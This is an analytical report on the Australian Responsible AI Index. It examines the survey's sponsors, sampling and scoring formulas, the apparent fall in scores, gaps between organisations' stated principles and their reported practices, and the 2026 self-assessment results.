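# The Australian Responsible AI Index: method, findings and use by the National AI Centre

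## What is the Responsible AI Index, and how is its score calculated?

The Australian Responsible AI Index is a survey that scores organisations out of 100 on how many responsible AI practices they have adopted. The research firm Fifth Quadrant has run it four times since 2021, with a little over 400 organisations each time, and publishes the average score as a national benchmark. The average in 2025 was 43.

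Responsible AI means designing and using AI with attention to fairness, safety, transparency and accountability. The Australian Government's version is the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), which contains eight voluntary principles. AI systems should benefit people, society and the environment, respect human rights and autonomy, treat people fairly, keep personal data private and secure, work reliably and safely, and be open about when and how they affect someone. People should also be able to challenge what an AI system has done to them (contestability), and somebody identifiable should answer for the results (accountability). These principles are general enough that a business can agree with all of them without changing what it does, so a survey of specific actions is useful. Fifth Quadrant calls these actions practices. Examples include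 setting up an AI risk committee and reviewing training data for bias.

The National AI Centre (NAIC), the government body that promotes AI adoption by Australian industry, has sponsored the two most recent editions of the Index. CSIRO, the national science agency, was still coordinating the centre when it published *New report to help business implement responsible AI* in mid-2023. The centre has since become part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In March 2023 the NAIC launched the Responsible AI Network, a programme for bringing responsible AI guidance to business. That month, the department's ministerial brief *Launch of the Responsible AI Index Report by the Gradient Institute* (2023) suggested the Index as a benchmark for the network.

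### Who makes the Index, and who pays for it

Catriona Wallace, an Australian technology entrepreneur, came up with the idea for the Index and developed it with Fifth Quadrant. She founded the firm, according to a profile by Advance, a network for Australians working abroad. According to Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024), the firm and Wallace jointly own the Index's intellectual property, so the government sponsors a product it does not own.

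The index was originally credited to a different group of organisations. IAG, a large general insurer, announced that Ethical AI Advisory and Gradient Institute had produced the 2021 edition in partnership with Fifth Quadrant, with sponsorship from IAG and the telecommunications company Telstra. Ethical AI Advisory was a consultancy led by Wallace. In a notice on the press release service PRWire, it offered boards and executives advice on an ethical approach to AI. Gradient Institute is a non-profit that researches ethics, accountability and transparency in AI systems. Its announcement, *The Responsible AI Index report has launched*, presents the 2021 report as an Australian first.

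Transurban, a toll-road operator, replaced Telstra as IAG's co-sponsor for the second edition. According to a Fifth Quadrant release (2023), Wallace led the work with support from the research partner, Gradient Institute, which IAG founded and also sponsors. The NAIC has been the sole sponsor of the index since 2024.

| Edition | Fieldwork | Organisations | Sponsor | Basis of the score | Mean score |
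|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Dates not stated | 416 | IAG, Telstra | Self-ratings and 13 actions | 62 |
| 2022 | 24 October–9 November 2022 | 439 | IAG, Transurban | Self-ratings and 13 actions | 62 |
| 2024 | 11 March–22 April 2024 | 413 | NAIC | 38 practices | 44 |
| 2025 | 2 April–5 May 2025 | 418 | NAIC | 45 practices | 43 |

(The 2022 edition came out in 2023, and some documents, the ministerial brief among them, call it the 2023 report. It is the same survey.)

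Fifth Quadrant also sells services in the field it measures. The August 2025 press release, reproduced in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool*, describes the company as a "research and advisory firm". An article on the online version of the Index, Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*, ends by inviting readers to see how the firm helps organisations "move from commitment to control". The download page for the latest report, Fifth Quadrant's *Responsible AI Index 2025*, has a newsletter sign-up with a notice that the firm uses people's contact details to get in touch about its products and services. A low national score is good for this kind of business, so the firm has a stake in the result, and it chooses what to count and how to describe that result. There is no sign that anyone has manipulated the numbers,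 and Fifth Quadrant publishes enough of its method for an outsider to rebuild the 2024 average from the individual answers.

### Who answers the questions

Fifth Quadrant recruits respondents through a specialist business-to-business online panel, a commercial pool of people who take part in surveys. The questionnaire took 10 minutes in 2022 and has taken 15 since. Respondents must have significant influence over AI strategy in an organisation with at least 20 employees, and since 2024 that organisation must already use AI or be in the process of introducing it. In the 2024 sample, 81% of organisations already used AI and 19% were still introducing it. The 2022 edition also admitted organisations that only intended to start within 12 months, and these made up 11% of its sample.

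As a result, the Index excludes businesses with fewer than 20 staff, which make up the great majority of Australian businesses. It also excludes organisations that have considered AI and decided against it, and those that have not yet considered it. Organisations whose employees use chatbots on their own initiative, with nobody in charge of an AI strategy, are unlikely to be included either, though they probably have some of the weakest responsible AI practices. In the 2024 edition, 58% of the organisations sampled had 250 or more staff.

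Mixing sizes, industries and locations keeps any one industry from dominating the sample, but the respondents are still panel members rather than a random sample, and the entry rules still exclude some organisations. It is therefore hard to accept the claim in *Designing Responsible AI Systems*, Fifth Quadrant's case study of the earlier Index, that this mix gives "an accurate representation of the Australian business landscape". The 2022 sample had too many technology and telecommunications firms, so Fifth Quadrant weighted it to match the industry mix of its 2021 sample and make the two years comparable. This made the samples similar to each other, but not necessarily to the wider economy.

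One person answers on behalf of the whole organisation. A chief information officer may know well whether developers test their models but have only a vague idea of what the legal department has done. In 2024, the largest groups of respondents were general managers (23%) and chief information or technology officers (17%). Heads of AI governance, risk or ethics made up 5%.

### The first formula: mostly self-ratings

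In the first two editions, 75% of the score came from respondents' ratings of their own organisation. They rated its performance from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (excellent) on 16 statements, including one about robust processes for keeping AI systems within the law and another about hiring a diverse workforce. The statements fell into five equally weighted categories: strategy and leadership, governance, data and security, people and skills, and monitoring and review. The remaining 25% came from a tally of how many of 13 actions the organisation had taken, such as sourcing legal advice about liability or reviewing algorithms for bias. Fifth Quadrant's *Responsible AI Index 2022* presents the tally as a correction for respondents who rate themselves too highly.

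The 13 actions make up only a quarter of the score, so they only weakly correct for respondents' generous or harsh ratings of their own organisations. If ratings convert straight into points, an organisation that has taken none of the actions but whose respondent gives it ten out of ten on every statement scores 75 (own arithmetic, like every worked score below), well above the average. An organisation that has taken all 13 actions but whose respondent gives it five out of ten throughout, perhaps from knowing more about what can go wrong, scores 62.5, almost exactly the average.

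The actual average scores also came mostly from self-ratings. On average, 23% of organisations reported taking each of the 13 actions in 2022, which yields about 6 of the 25 available points. The other 56 of that year's 62 points must have come from the self-ratings, which implies an average rating of about 7.5 out of 10. Between 2021 and 2022, average take-up of the actions fell from 29% to 23%, but the mean score rose slightly, from 61.6 to 62.1, because respondents' higher ratings of their own organisations more than offset the fall.

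### The formula since 2024: counting practices

Fifth Quadrant dropped the self-ratings from the score in 2024 and replaced the 13 actions with 38 practices, sorted into five dimensions: accountability and oversight (12 practices), safety and resilience (9), fairness (6), transparency (6), and explainability and contestability (5). For each practice, an organisation gets 2 points if it has implemented it, 1 point if it plans to do so in the next 12 months, and 0 otherwise. The maximum is 76 points. Fifth Quadrant then rescales each dimension to 20, so that the five count equally and the total runs from 0 to 100. As a formula:

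score = the sum, over the five dimensions, of 20 × (2 × practices implemented + practices planned) ÷ (2 × practices in the dimension)

The total decides the maturity level. Scores of 0–24 are Emerging, 25–49 Developing, 50–69 Implementing and 70–100 Leading.

Asking respondents about specific practices is clearly better than asking how well they think they are doing. They can still misremember or exaggerate, but "have you set up an AI risk committee?" leaves less room for that than a scale from poor to excellent. The score still needs careful interpretation because it includes credit for plans and gives unequal dimensions equal weight.

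An organisation that has implemented no responsible AI practices but plans to implement all of them would get 1 of 2 possible points for each practice. This would give it half the marks in every dimension and a score of 50, six points above the national average. It would fall in the Implementing band, which Fifth Quadrant describes as organisations that are "actively implementing responsible AI practices". The score combines points for implemented and planned practices without showing the proportion of each.

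The rescaling also makes a practice worth more in a dimension that has fewer of them, because each dimension carries 20 points. Each of the 12 practices in accountability and oversight is worth 1.7 points when implemented, while each of the five in explainability and contestability is worth 4. An organisation that has implemented all 12 accountability practices, and plans no others, scores 20 and counts as Emerging. One that has implemented all 11 practices across the transparency and explainability dimensions, and plans no others, scores 40 and counts as Developing. If that second organisation also declares that it plans to implement the other 27 practices within a year, it gains 30 points and becomes Leading, with fewer than a third of the practices implemented.

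Equal weights for the dimensions are a defensible choice. Without them, accountability would count for more than twice as much as explainability because Fifth Quadrant asked more questions about it. But equal weights also make a practice's value depend on how many other practices are in its dimension, which is unrelated to how much harm it prevents. Within a dimension, every practice has the same weight, so monitoring industry standards earns as many points as assessing an AI system's effects on people. The published scoring also has no category for practices that don't apply, so an organisation that only buys finished AI products loses points for not reviewing training data, even if it has none of its own.

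Fifth Quadrant published the share of organisations that had implemented or planned each of the 38 practices. That is enough to take the 2024 average apart:

| Dimension | Practices | Points for each one implemented | Average share implemented | Average share planned | Mean score out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability and oversight | 12 | 1.7 | 26% | 19% | 7.2 |
| Safety and resilience | 9 | 2.2 | 30% | 20% | 8.0 |
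| Fairness | 6 | 3.3 | 33% | 22% | 8.9 |
| Transparency | 6 | 3.3 | 37% | 23% | 9.7 |
| Explainability and contestability | 5 | 4.0 | 37% | 24% | 9.9 |

(Own arithmetic from the published percentages.)

The dimension scores add up to 43.6, which rounds to the published national score of 44 for 2024. About 33 of those points come from practices that organisations had implemented, and about 11, or a quarter of the score, come from practices they planned.

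The 2025 edition keeps the same rules but lengthens the list to 45 practices, divided 13, 11, 7, 8 and 6 among the dimensions in the same order. The additions come from the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, government guidance of September 2024 with ten "guardrails" on matters such as risk management, human oversight, testing and supply chain transparency. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) maps the guardrails onto the five existing dimensions and treats the overall score as comparable with that of 2024. The comparison is broadly fair, but a longer list makes it harder to keep the same score. If the seven extra practices were pure additions, an organisation that scored 100 in 2024 and kept its existing practices but adopted none of the new ones would score 84 in 2025. The longer list could easily account for the one-point fall in the mean, from 44 to 43.

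In October 2025 the government replaced the guardrails with the Guidance for AI Adoption, which has six essential practices. Fifth Quadrant now describes the Index as aligned with the new guidance, although fieldwork for the 2025 edition finished five months before the guidance appeared.

### Why the average fell from 62 to 44

Fifth Quadrant changed how it calculated the score for 2024. It warned against reading the sharp drop in the mean since 2022 as a real decline, because most of the 2024 data "cannot be tracked to previous years". As the decomposition above shows, the change was bound to lower the score because it removed self-ratings, which had supplied about 56 of the 62 points in 2022.

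The old formula can be roughly applied to both years, because both surveys also asked respondents to rate, from 0 to 10, their organisation's capability to design and build a responsible AI system. The average rating was 7.8 in 2022 and 7.4 in 2024. This estimate uses that rating in place of the 16 statements, keeps their old weight of 75%, and gives the remaining 25% to the average share of listed practices that organisations had implemented (23% in 2022, 31% in 2024). The result is 64 for 2022 and 63 for 2024, a fall of about one point instead of 18. These figures are too rough to quote as Index scores, because one question is a poor substitute for 16 and the two lists of practices differ.

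The individual practices tell against a decline too. Some items kept nearly the same wording from one edition to the next, and none of these fell. The share of organisations that had sourced legal advice about liability rose from 23% to 35%, the share that had developed materials to explain AI decisions from 26% to 39%, and the share that had hired a more diverse workforce from 18% to 28%. Others stood still: 22% had assessed risks and opportunities for human rights in both years, and 24% had reviewed global best practice. (An item about vendors did drop, from 25% to 18%, but it had changed from reviewing a vendor's systems and processes to assessing its claims about performance.)

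The 2024 percentages are not enough to show an improvement since 2022. The 2022 sample included organisations that had not yet begun to introduce AI and so had less reason to have taken any of these steps. Leaving them out in 2024 would by itself raise the percentages. Fifth Quadrant also split a single list of actions into five separate questions, each with its own heading, which may have prompted people to tick more actions.

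The maturity levels add to the confusion because their score ranges changed along with the formula. In 2022 the levels were Planning (0–49), Initiating (50–64), Developing (65–79) and Maturing (80 and above). An organisation with a score of 44 would have been at the Planning level in 2022, but the same score is classed as Developing in 2024.

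## How mature are Australian organisations, and which practices do they lack?

Most organisations in the Index have adopted some responsible AI practices but lack most of those listed. In both 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds scored below 50, and the average organisation had adopted about a third of the listed practices.

| Maturity level | Share of organisations, 2024 | Share of organisations, 2025 | Average practices in place, 2024 (of 38) | Average practices in place, 2025 (of 45) |
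|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging (0–24) | 16% | 17% | 4–5 | 4–5 |
| Developing (25–49) | 48% | 48% | 9–10 | 11–12 |
| Implementing (50–69) | 28% | 23% | 16 | 18–19 |
| Leading (70–100) | 8% | 12% | 28 | 32–33 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 12 | 14 |

(The 14 is own arithmetic from the published take-up of each practice. The 12 comes from Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024).)

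The higher counts in 2025 are mostly due to the longer list of practices. As a share of the list, the average was 32% in both years, and Leading organisations slipped from 74% to 72%. The names of the levels also overstate how much organisations have done. An average Implementing organisation in 2025 had about 41% of the practices in place, and it scored 57 only because planned practices also earn points.

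The seven practices added to the list may not have lowered the mean from 44 to 43, because they were about as common as the other 38 (33% on average, against 32%). If the fall is more than rounding, a more likely cause is that organisations planned fewer practices. This is hard to check because the 2025 report leaves out the figures for planned practices.

### Did anything change between 2024 and 2025?

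Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) reports a one-point decline in the mean and calls it encouraging that more organisations "are advancing to the leading stage". Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

A one-point fall in the mean score is well within the difference that chance could produce between two random samples of about 400 organisations. That difference depends on how much individual scores vary. Fifth Quadrant does not publish their standard deviation, but the mean score and number of organisations it gives for each maturity level in 2025 imply about 20 points (own estimate, like all the tests below). With that much variation, the difference between the two sample means has a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points either way.

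The rise in Leading organisations, from 33 of 413 to 50 of 418, falls just short of statistical significance. If the true share had stayed the same, random samples would differ by at least this much about 6% of the time, and the usual threshold is 5%. Leading is also only one of four levels, and it gets the attention because the change is welcome. The Implementing share fell by slightly more. Across all four levels together, chance alone would produce a shift this large about one time in six.

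These tests assume a random sample, but the respondents came from a commercial online panel. At a survey researchers' conference, the pollster Gary Langer quoted the position of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) that reporting a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is "misleading" (Langer, 2026). The margins here are therefore useful only for discounting changes, because a change that would be unremarkable in a random sample is no more credible in a panel. In its guide to good practice, AAPOR (2022) also tells researchers who want to measure change to keep the measure the same, but the Index went from 38 practices to 45.

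An international survey did find improvement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives an average responsible AI maturity of 2.3 on a four-level scale, up from 2.0 a year earlier. Asia-Pacific (excluding China) had the highest average, at 2.5. The data come from a survey of about 500 organisations for McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Neither publication gives a separate result for Australia or a way to convert its scale into Responsible AI Index scores.

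### Which practices are common, and which are rare?

The table covers every practice that was among the five most or five least adopted in either year.

| Practice | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Documented the AI development process | 49% | 49% |
| Informed stakeholders about the use of AI | 46% | 41% |
| Told end users how their personal data is used | 43% | 40% |
| Kept up rigorous project management and bias monitoring | 41% | 38% |
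| Ran an internal communications programme about AI tools | 41% | 36% |
| Developed materials to explain AI decisions | 39% | 42% |
| Reviewed training data and algorithms for bias | 35% | 41% |
| Required training for developers and deployers of AI | 29% | 24% |
| Designated roles with responsibility for responsible AI | 27% | 25% |
| Engaged business leadership on responsible AI | 25% | 28% |
| Reviewed global best practice | 24% | 27% |
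| Put in specific controls for self-learning or autonomous AI | 23% | 23% |
| Assessed risks and opportunities for human rights | 22% | 25% |
| Assessed vendors' claims about performance | 18% | 21% |

Checking vendors' claims was the least common practice on the list in both years, even though most organisations (62% in 2024 and 67% in 2025) used AI systems developed by third-party vendors. At most about three in ten of these users had checked a vendor's claims in either year. This is probably the most serious gap, because a company that buys a finished product usually can't inspect the training data or the algorithm, and testing the vendor's claims is one of the few checks available. In 2024, 69% of organisations had neither made such a check nor planned to. Even among Leading organisations, only half had assessed vendors' claims in 2025.

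The figure for documentation, at the other end of the list, may be too high. The survey describes the practice as covering data sources, model architecture, training procedures and deployment steps, but only 34% of organisations in 2025 developed AI systems in-house. Some of the other organisations that reported this practice may have commissioned a system and kept its documentation. Others may have read the question loosely and counted their notes on setting up a product they had bought.

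Controls for autonomous systems also lag behind their use. In 2025, 37% of organisations used AI agents, which can make decisions and carry out tasks with some independence, but only 23% had specific controls for self-learning or autonomous AI. A larger share (37%) had a way for a person to intervene in critical AI decisions.

Fifth Quadrant's conclusion that organisations put technical documentation ahead of governance is only partly right. In 2025, 36% had developed best practice guidelines and 33% had an AI risk or governance committee, both slightly above the average for all practices. Fewer had put someone in charge of responsible AI or required training for the people who build and deploy AI.

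Of the 38 practices in both editions, only three changed by more than sampling error, which is about six points for a practice with typical take-up. More organisations used tools to mitigate bias (28% to 39%), set up a risk committee (26% to 33%), and monitored outcomes for customers or employees (25% to 32%). Chance alone would produce about two changes of that size in 38 comparisons, so only the rise in the use of bias-mitigation tools stands out.

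### Size, experience and industry

Larger organisations score somewhat higher:

| Employees | Mean score, 2024 | Mean score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 20–99 | 42 | 40 |
| 100–249 | 39 | 41 |
| 250–999 | 45 | 45 |
| 1,000 or more | 47 | 47 |

Each size band contains roughly 100 organisations, so the change in order between the two smallest bands means little. The advantage of organisations with at least 250 staff appears in both years and is the best supported of the group differences, but it is modest. In 2025, organisations with 1,000 or more employees had 16 practices in place on average, against 13 for those with 20 to 99. Some of the difference may come from the list of practices, since Fifth Quadrant acknowledges that some may be more relevant to larger organisations. A governance committee, for example, makes more sense in a bank than in a firm of 30 people.

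The evidence on experience is much less consistent. In 2025, organisations that had used AI for at least four years scored 54, compared with 42 for newer users, and Fifth Quadrant calls it a "fundamental finding" that experience and scale enable maturity. But in 2024, users with at least four years' experience averaged about 43, slightly below newer users. Organisations in their first year of using AI scored 46 that year, those with one to three years 45, those with four to seven years 39, and those with more than seven years 53.

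The 11-point rise among experienced users in a single year probably reflects a different mix of respondents. It is too large to be sampling error, and experienced users are unlikely to have improved that much while the average for all AI users fell by a point. They made up 31% of AI users in the 2024 sample and 21% in 2025, and the 2025 group may have contained more organisations that were already doing well. Until a further edition repeats the 2025 result, it is weak evidence that responsible practice improves with time.

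Industry rankings are even less reliable. Retail and hospitality had the lowest score in 2024, at 38, and tied with information media and telecommunications for the highest in 2025, at 47. Professional services fell from first place with 48 to second last with 41. Each of these retail and professional services scores is based on about 50 organisations, so the change from one year to the next has a margin of error of about eight points either way. Retail's nine-point rise is just outside that margin, but one change of this size among eight industries is not surprising. Chance has also probably lowered the score of an industry that comes last in a small sample, so it tends to score higher the next time.

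Transport and logistics scored lowest in 2025, with 38, but that score is based on only 39 organisations. Media and telecommunications (47) and financial services (45) scored high that year. McKinsey also found technology, media, telecommunications and financial services ahead of other sectors, which gives those high scores a little outside support.

### Do organisations with riskier uses govern AI better?

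The 2025 edition added a risk score, which counts how many of ten uses labelled high risk an organisation has. Four are types of technology: computer vision, AI agents, robotics and predictive analytics. Three are internal uses: recruitment, legal and compliance work, and managing employees' performance. The last three involve customers: changing prices, recommending products and personalising services based on a customer's past behaviour. Fifth Quadrant uses the score to sort the 351 organisations already using AI into four groups.

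| Risk group | Uses, out of ten | Mean Index score | Used AI for four years or more | Had conducted impact assessments | Had conducted regular, rigorous testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0–1 | 34 | 15% | 19% | 25% |
| Low | 2–3 | 40 | 16% | 29% | 37% |
| Moderate | 4–5 | 46 | 23% | 33% | 33% |
| High | 6 or more | 58 | 32% | 51% | 49% |

Fifth Quadrant takes the rise from 34 to 58 as a sign of "mature risk management approaches". On this reading, organisations recognise when a use of AI is risky and strengthen their governance to match.

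The other possibility is that larger and more experienced users of AI do more of everything, including risky uses and responsible practices. The design of the risk score supports this explanation because it counts uses without weighing how dangerous they are. A camera that counts stock adds as much to the score as one that recognises faces, so a high score mainly shows that an organisation uses AI in many ways.

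Size and experience can't account for the whole difference, though. The highest-risk group has 17 percentage points more experienced users than the lowest, and experienced users score 12 points higher, which explains about 2 of the 24 points. The gap between the largest and smallest organisations is 7 points, so size could explain at most about 7 more, and only if the highest-risk group consisted entirely of the largest organisations and the lowest-risk group of the smallest. (These are rough own estimates that assume the two effects simply add up.)

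Much of the rest could come from how the survey measures practices. Respondents say whether their organisation has done something, but not for how many of its AI systems. An organisation with five kinds of AI has at least five systems it could assess for impact and can report the practice after assessing one, while an organisation with a single chatbot has only that system to assess. Some respondents may also be more inclined than others to tick boxes, which would raise both scores. Fifth Quadrant could test these explanations by comparing organisations of the same size that use the same number of AI technologies, but it has not published this comparison.

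Even if the favourable reading is correct, the highest-risk group still has much to improve. All of these organisations engage in at least six of the uses that the Index labels high risk, yet about half had not conducted impact assessments, and about half had not tested their models regularly and rigorously.

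## How large is the gap between what organisations say and what they do?

Fifth Quadrant put this "say-do gap" at 58 percentage points in 2022 and 49 in 2024. It takes the share of organisations that agree with a favourable statement about their AI and subtracts the share that report a related practice. Organisations describe their AI more favourably than their reported practices suggest, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which practice Fifth Quadrant compares with each statement and on what it counts as agreement.

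In 2022, respondents said whether they agreed with eight statements, one for each of Australia's AI Ethics Principles. A summary of the results, Fifth Quadrant's *The Responsible AI Index* (2022), pairs each statement with one action. For example, 85% agreed that their leadership could be held accountable for the impact of its AI systems, and 23% had engaged business leadership on responsible AI. Across the eight pairs, average agreement was 82% and average take-up of the actions was 24%, which gives the 58 points. (The summary prints the average agreement as 84%, which doesn't match its own figures.)

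The 82% combines respondents who agreed (51% on average) with those who strongly agreed (31%). Counting only strong agreement would cut the gap from 58 points to 7 (own arithmetic, like the other recalculations below). That would understate the gap, because someone who merely agrees is still making a claim. But most of the gap comes from respondents who chose the milder answer, and agreeing with a favourable statement about your own employer takes little thought. Only 66% of the 2022 sample already used AI, so at least 19% of organisations agreed with the statement on accountability before they were using any AI.

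### The 2024 calculation

The 2024 edition used the same eight principles but changed nearly all the practices:

| Principle | Statement | Agreed | Practice | Reported it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | Our AI's measurable benefits outweigh its costs | 77% | Conducted impact assessments | 26% | 51 |
| Human-centred values | Our AI is human-centred at its core | 82% | Assessed risks and opportunities for human rights | 22% | 60 |
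| Fairness | We have robust processes to minimise unfair treatment | 69% | Selected fairness metrics | 35% | 34 |
| Privacy and security | Our AI complies with privacy and security regulations | 84% | Reported security vulnerabilities | 31% | 53 |
| Reliability and safety | Our AI is designed to be safe and not to harm or deceive | 82% | Conducted safety risk assessments | 37% | 45 |
| Transparency | We can show and explain how algorithms work | 76% | Publicly reported on AI systems' limits and uses | 29% | 47 |
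| Contestability | We have a timely process for challenging AI | 73% | Set up recourse mechanisms for the public | 30% | 43 |
| Accountability | Our leadership can be held accountable for AI's impact | 79% | Designated roles with responsibility for responsible AI | 27% | 52 |

Fifth Quadrant gives the averages as 78% and 29%, a gap of 49 points. The eight practices average 29.6%, so the gap is closer to 48 points, though the difference is minor.

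The 29% is the average take-up of eight separate practices. The share of organisations that had implemented all eight can't be higher than 22%, the take-up of the least common practice, and is probably much lower. The press has tended to treat the 29% as a group of organisations. Western Independent's *AI accountability in business*, for example, reported that 78% of businesses agreed with the statements but only 29% had implemented "these practices".

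### What a gap of this kind can prove

Subtracting one percentage from the other does give some information about individual organisations. If 82% agree that their AI is human-centred and 22% have assessed human rights, then even if every organisation in the 22% also agreed, another 60% must have agreed without making the assessment. In general:

share that agreed but lacked the practice ≥ share that agreed − share with the practice

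The gap is therefore the minimum share of organisations that agreed with the statement but lacked the practice. The true share could be higher, because some organisations with the practice may not have agreed with the statement. For human-centred values, the true share is between 60% and 78%, since only 78% lacked the practice. Fifth Quadrant could work out the exact share from the individual responses, but it publishes only the totals for each question.

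An organisation in this group has contradicted itself only if the statement can't be true without the practice. In most of the eight pairs, it can be. A company can comply with privacy law without reporting a security vulnerability, perhaps because it hasn't found one. Its leaders can be held accountable even if nobody has a designated responsible AI role, because directors' legal duties already cover their company's use of AI, according to *Beware the gap* (2024), a report by ASIC, Australia's regulator of companies and financial services. And "human-centred at its core" is so vague that it is hard to name a practice it requires.

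The pairs for safety and fairness are more convincing. An organisation can hardly know that a system is safe without assessing its risks, or call its process for preventing unfair treatment robust without some measure of fairness. But it might rely on a different practice from the one in the table. In 2024, organisations had implemented an average of two of the six fairness practices in the survey, so all of the 69% that agreed with the fairness statement could have implemented at least one. This is unlikely, but it is consistent with the published percentages.

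The size of the gap also depends on which practice is compared with each statement. For transparency, the gap is 47 points if the practice is publicly reporting on AI systems' limits, 37 if it is developing materials to explain AI decisions, and 30 if it is informing stakeholders that the organisation uses AI. Fifth Quadrant used the second of these in 2022, and it fits the statement better than public reporting does. The privacy gap falls from 53 to 41 if the practice is telling end users how the organisation uses their personal data, and the fairness gap falls from 34 to 28 if it is monitoring for bias. Using the practice with the smallest gap for each of these three principles lowers the overall gap from 48 to 44. Other choices would raise it. For example, comparing the safety statement with checking vendors' claims about performance would widen the safety gap from 45 to 64.

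The best evidence of a contradiction comes from two survey answers that Fifth Quadrant did not compare. In 2025, 80% of organisations agreed they had a timely process for people to challenge their AI, but only 36% reported having developed a formal process for challenging AI-driven decisions. At least 44% therefore claimed a process without reporting a formal one. Some may have meant an ordinary complaints line, and others may have skipped a box in a long list, which the survey counts as not having the practice. But the two answers are close enough in meaning that these explanations probably don't account for all of the 44%.

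Steve Nuttall, a director of Fifth Quadrant, told Western Independent he thought the gap arose because businesses had not been properly exposed to the detail of putting AI into practice. On this view, respondents sincerely believe the statements because they don't know what it would take to make those statements true. Exaggeration could produce the same survey answers.

### The 2025 version

For the 2025 index, Fifth Quadrant measured what it calls confidence instead of agreement. Respondents rated their organisation's performance from 0 to 10 in 13 areas, and a rating of 8 or more counts as high confidence. The areas cover nine of the ten guardrails in the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, leaving out supply chain transparency. That guardrail includes checking vendors' claims, the least common practice in the survey.

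Each gap in the table is recalculated from the figures in Fifth Quadrant's chart, using the average where a guardrail has two ratings or two practices.

| Guardrail | Rated 8–10 | Reported the practice | Gap, recomputed | Gap, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 58% | 23% | 35 | 35 |
| Data governance | 59% | 30% | 29 | 25 |
| Contestability | 57% | 30% | 27 | 27 |
| Accountability and governance | 51%, 50% | 25%, 24% | 26 | 27 |
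| Testing and monitoring | 54%, 56% | 34%, 31% | 23 | 33 |
| Stakeholder engagement | 48%, 54% | 34%, 24% | 22 | 23 |
| Risk management | 51% | 30% | 21 | 21 |
| Transparency | 54% | 41% | 13 | 13 |
| Compliance | 52%, 52% | 49%, 36% | 10 | 10 |

The gap printed for testing and monitoring is almost certainly a mistake. Fifth Quadrant's August 2025 press release, *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool to drive productivity* (2025), puts confidence at 55% and implementation at 33%, a difference of 22 points, but reports a gap of 33 points. Somebody probably entered the implementation rate instead of the gap. The error affects the findings, because Fifth Quadrant names testing and monitoring alongside human oversight as having the largest gaps. With a gap of 22 points, testing and monitoring ranks fifth of nine.

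The human oversight gap has a different problem, because the rating and the practice don't match closely. The rating was about whether people can effectively step in when a system makes errors, while the practice in the chart is the narrower one of having specific controls for the self-learning or autonomous nature of an AI system. The same survey included a better match, since 37% of organisations had mechanisms for a person to intervene in critical AI decisions. Using that practice reduces the gap from 35 points to 21. The press release nonetheless uses the narrower figure to claim that only 23% "have fully implemented human oversight".

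The cut-off at 8 is also a choice. Another 30% of respondents rated their human oversight at 6 or 7, and counting them as confident would widen the gap to 65 points. No cut-off is obviously right, because a given score out of ten doesn't mean the respondent has done anything in particular.

### Why the three editions don't show a trend

The recomputed 2025 gaps average 23 points, less than half the 2024 figure, but they count organisations that gave themselves at least eight out of ten, which is harder than agreeing with a statement. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that organisations had become more consistent. The 2025 survey also repeated the eight statements about the ethics principles, so the 2024 method can be applied to the 2025 answers. It gives 80% agreement and 29% practice, a gap of 51 points. The 2024 gap was 48 points, and a rise of three points could easily be chance.

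The gap's fall from 58 to 49 between 2022 and 2024 is harder to explain away. Seven of the eight practices used in 2022 have a close match in the 2024 survey, and on those seven alone the gap still falls from 57 to 47. But the survey's entry rules and question layout also changed in 2024, and either change could have narrowed the gap even if organisations behaved no differently.

Some of the 2022 pairs appear in all three surveys, and their gaps changed in different ways. The gap between agreeing with the statement about a timely process for challenging AI and having recourse mechanisms fell from 57 points to 43, then rose to 50. The rise came entirely from agreement, which went from 73% to 80% while the share of organisations with recourse mechanisms stayed at 30%. The gap between agreeing with the statement about leaders' accountability and engaging business leadership fell from 62 points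 to 54, then to 53.

### The 2026 self-assessment results

In August 2025, Fifth Quadrant released an online version of the Index that any organisation can complete to get a tailored report. Nearly 250 had completed it when Fifth Quadrant published the results in 2026. Their mean score was 44, close to the 2025 panel's 43, and Fifth Quadrant takes this as a sign that 44 is "a fair reading of the national picture".

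The averages match, but little else does:

| | 2025 panel | Self-assessment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 43 | 44 |
| Emerging | 17% | 31% |
| Developing or Implementing | 71% | 48% |
| Leading | 12% | 21% |
| Engaged business leadership on responsible AI | 28% | 53% |
| Set up an AI risk or governance committee | 33% | 45% |
| Reviewed training data and algorithms for bias | 41% | 32% |
| Set up recourse mechanisms for the public | 30% | 21% |
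| Put in controls for self-learning or autonomous AI | 23% | 17% |
| Accountability score, out of 20 | 7 | 9 or 10 |
| Fairness score, out of 20 | 9 | 7 |
| Average self-rating, out of 10 | 7.4 | 5.9 |

Tool users were much more likely than panel members to score at either end of the scale, by margins too large to be sampling error. They were stronger on governance and weaker on fairness, whereas accountability was the panel's weakest dimension. The means match because these differences happen to cancel out. If the panel and the tool had both measured the same national population accurately, their other results should have been similar too.

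Tool users also may not represent the country's businesses. They chose to assess their responsible AI practices, so they probably care or worry about the subject more than most businesses do. Both sets of results rely on organisations' descriptions of themselves, so they could agree and still share the same error.

People who use the tool to get a useful report on their own organisation have a reason to answer carefully, while panel members may just want to finish the survey. This could partly explain the tool users' lower self-rating. Fifth Quadrant concludes that tool users "are not overstating their progress", because their self-rating of 5.9 out of 10 is close to their measured maturity. But 5.9 out of 10 is 59 out of 100, which is 15 points above their mean score. The self-rating and the Index score also measure different things, so comparing them is weak evidence of whether users overstate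 their progress.

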